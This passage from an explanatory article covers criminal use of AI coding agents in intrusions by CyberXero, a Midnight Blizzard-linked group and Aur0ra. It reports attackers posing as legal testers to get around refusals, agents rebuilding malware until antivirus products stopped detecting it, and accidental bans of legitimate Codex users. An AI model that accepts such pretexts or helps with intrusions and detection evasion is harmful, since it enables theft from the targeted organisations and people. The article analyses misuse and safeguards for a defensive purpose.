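OpenAI has had the same problem with Codex. Some Codex users received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse", including one who had been reverse engineering Samsung televisions. The first reports of bans date from 12 October 2026, and two weeks later an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental", VPNLab.io reported.

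### Warnings to victims

An AI company may know the name of a victim before the victim knows of the break-in. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the Chinese state-sponsored group in September 2025, then spent ten days working out the extent of the attacks, closing accounts and notifying affected organisations. Anthropic also worked with victims in the ShinyHunters cases.

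A warning helps most when it reaches an organisation while the intruder is still looking for a way in, because it can't bring back copied data. The seven Ukrainian companies that CyberXero studied would have had the most to gain from one. It is not public whether anyone warned them.

Before warning a site, the provider has to confirm the break-in, because a model sometimes reports one that never happened. Small sites are also hard to warn. A potter with an online shop, for example, may have no security contact and could reasonably take an email about hackers for a scam. Still, warnings disrupt legitimate users the least, because a mistaken one might waste an evening rather than stop somebody's work, as a mistaken ban can.

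### Anthropic's response to CyberXero

A search on 6 December 2026 found no public statement by Anthropic about CyberXero, though it could have missed a short comment to a reporter. Anthropic may be saving the case for a later misuse report. It publishes these reports months apart, and the latest came out before SOCRadar's findings.

The first of three missing facts is when, or whether, Anthropic closed CyberXero's accounts. SOCRadar judged that the attacks were still going on in early October, so any earlier ban had not ended them. After a ban, CyberXero might have opened a new account or carried on with other tools.

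The Claude model he used is also unknown. SOCRadar can probably identify it, because Claude Code's session logs normally include the name of the model that produced each reply.

The third missing fact, and the most useful for judging the safeguards, is whether Anthropic noticed him before SOCRadar did. If the company closed an account in August and CyberXero returned under another name, its detection worked but its bans were too easy to get around. If it learned of him from SOCRadar, he had been using Claude Code for up to three months without anyone at Anthropic recognising what he was doing.

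David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, said the public knew about the misuse described in the September report only because Anthropic had investigated and disrupted it. He warned that companies would stop sharing such findings unless somebody encouraged or required them to, Martin reported. The CyberXero case, by contrast, came to light through the attacker's carelessness and the work of an outside researcher.

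### What detection achieved against Midnight Blizzard

The most serious hacking case in the September report involves the group Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, the operation tied to Russian foreign intelligence. Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, defence and intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The count includes organisations the group broke into and those it only scanned or planned to attack.

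The group still managed to steal email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days using Claude to work out how the system was built. It took over WhatsApp accounts to copy conversations, and the targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

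The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that offered them malicious software. It was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had described this method in July, so Anthropic wasn't the only company following the group.

AI agents did much of the routine work. Some checked whether security products had begun to recognise the group's malicious programs. If a product had, the agents altered and rebuilt the program until the product no longer detected it. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognise an attacker's tools, because the attacker has to make new ones, but these agents could have a replacement ready before the defenders had gained much time.

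Anthropic's report gives dates and models only for its hacking cases as a group. They fall between December 2025 and August 2026 and involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, so the spies did all this without them. The extra safeguards on those two models may have worked, or attackers may mostly have been unable to get access to them.

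The Insider reported that Anthropic blocked the group's accounts and shared what it knew with authorities and industry partners. Losing Claude probably set the group back, since its rebuilding routine relied on AI and it would have had to connect another model or do the work by hand. But the group had already taken hundreds of gigabytes of data. Anthropic hasn't said how long the group used Claude before the company noticed, though the list of thefts suggests at least weeks.

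Detection may have to be very quick to protect the first victim. One suspected ShinyHunters break-in went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In such a case, closing the attacker's account a few days later mostly protects potential later victims.

### Aur0ra and Cursor

Aur0ra, a new ransomware group, used SpaceX's AI coding assistant, Cursor. Reuters reported the case on 27 August in *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026), drawing on data it had reviewed and on reports by Gambit Security and CloudSEK. Gambit had found the group's server open to the internet.

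The server held 28 chats with Cursor's agent from 8 April to 21 May. The attackers passed their break-ins off as legal testing, much as CyberXero later did, according to *Російськомовні хакери використали Cursor для кібератак* (Алєксєєв, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the Reuters article. Gambit counted hundreds of harmful operations. The agent helped look for passwords and administrator accounts, analysed weaknesses and suggested tools for getting into company networks.

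Reuters identified six of the victims, including the Belgian cleaning-products maker Christeyns, a German garage-door manufacturer and a British agency that certifies helicopter landing pads. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) gives a figure of 10 targets, but the group may not have managed to hack all of them.

The Hacker News reported that the attackers started with login details or an existing way in, and used Cursor for the work that followed. Somebody who has just bought access from a broker starts from the same position. Nothing links Aur0ra to CyberXero, but the case shows that AI can help buyers of access as well as sellers.

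Gambit estimated that AI sped up the attackers' work by roughly 30 to 50%. That is much more modest than some of Anthropic's descriptions of agents doing nearly all the work. Reuters could not establish how decisive Cursor's help was in each break-in, or whether the group stole data or demanded a ransom every time.

The case also raises the question of which company should watch for misuse. Cursor lets users choose among models from different companies. Cursor's maker is better placed to connect one customer's chats, while the model's developer may see only requests arriving from Cursor. Account-wide checks therefore work best if the two companies share what they find. The chats continued for six weeks, so any checks in place did not stop the group quickly.

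### Would attackers just use open-weight models?

Critics argue that restrictions only push attackers towards open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, which are the numbers it learns in training, and run it on their own hardware. The developer then has no account to close or usage history to examine. The user can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

People who study what their own devices, such as televisions, send to manufacturers are switching to open-weight models because of the blocks on reverse engineering, according to VPNLab.io. Criminals can also switch to these models.

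The maker of an open-weight model can limit misuse before release by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This can only partly work, because much of hacking is ordinary programming and knowledge of how networks work, and a model without that knowledge would be far less useful to everyone else.

Even a modest loss of skill could matter in a long attack, though. Suppose leaving the material out lowered a model's chance of completing each step from 90% to 80%. Its chance of finishing a five-step attack, with one try at each step, would drop from about 59% to 33%. Real attackers can try again or do the failed step themselves, so the effect would probably be smaller.

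Attackers could also train the missing material back in, since they would have the weights. Lawful testers who use the model would lose the same knowledge.

The critics are therefore right on their main point, that no provider can switch off a model that people run on their own machines. But criminals go to the trouble of stealing Claude keys and buying access from resellers, which would be hard to explain if free models served them just as well. One group in Anthropic's September report tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. CyberXero, too, kept using Claude Code after it had refused him several times, although he could have downloaded an open-weight model. He evidently thought getting around the refusals was worth the effort.

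Running a large model also takes expensive hardware. Many attackers would have to rent it, or pay a company that hosts the model, and that company can close accounts too.

Restrictions on the leading commercial models therefore seem to slow attackers down and lower the quality of their work, as long as those models are clearly better than the free ones.
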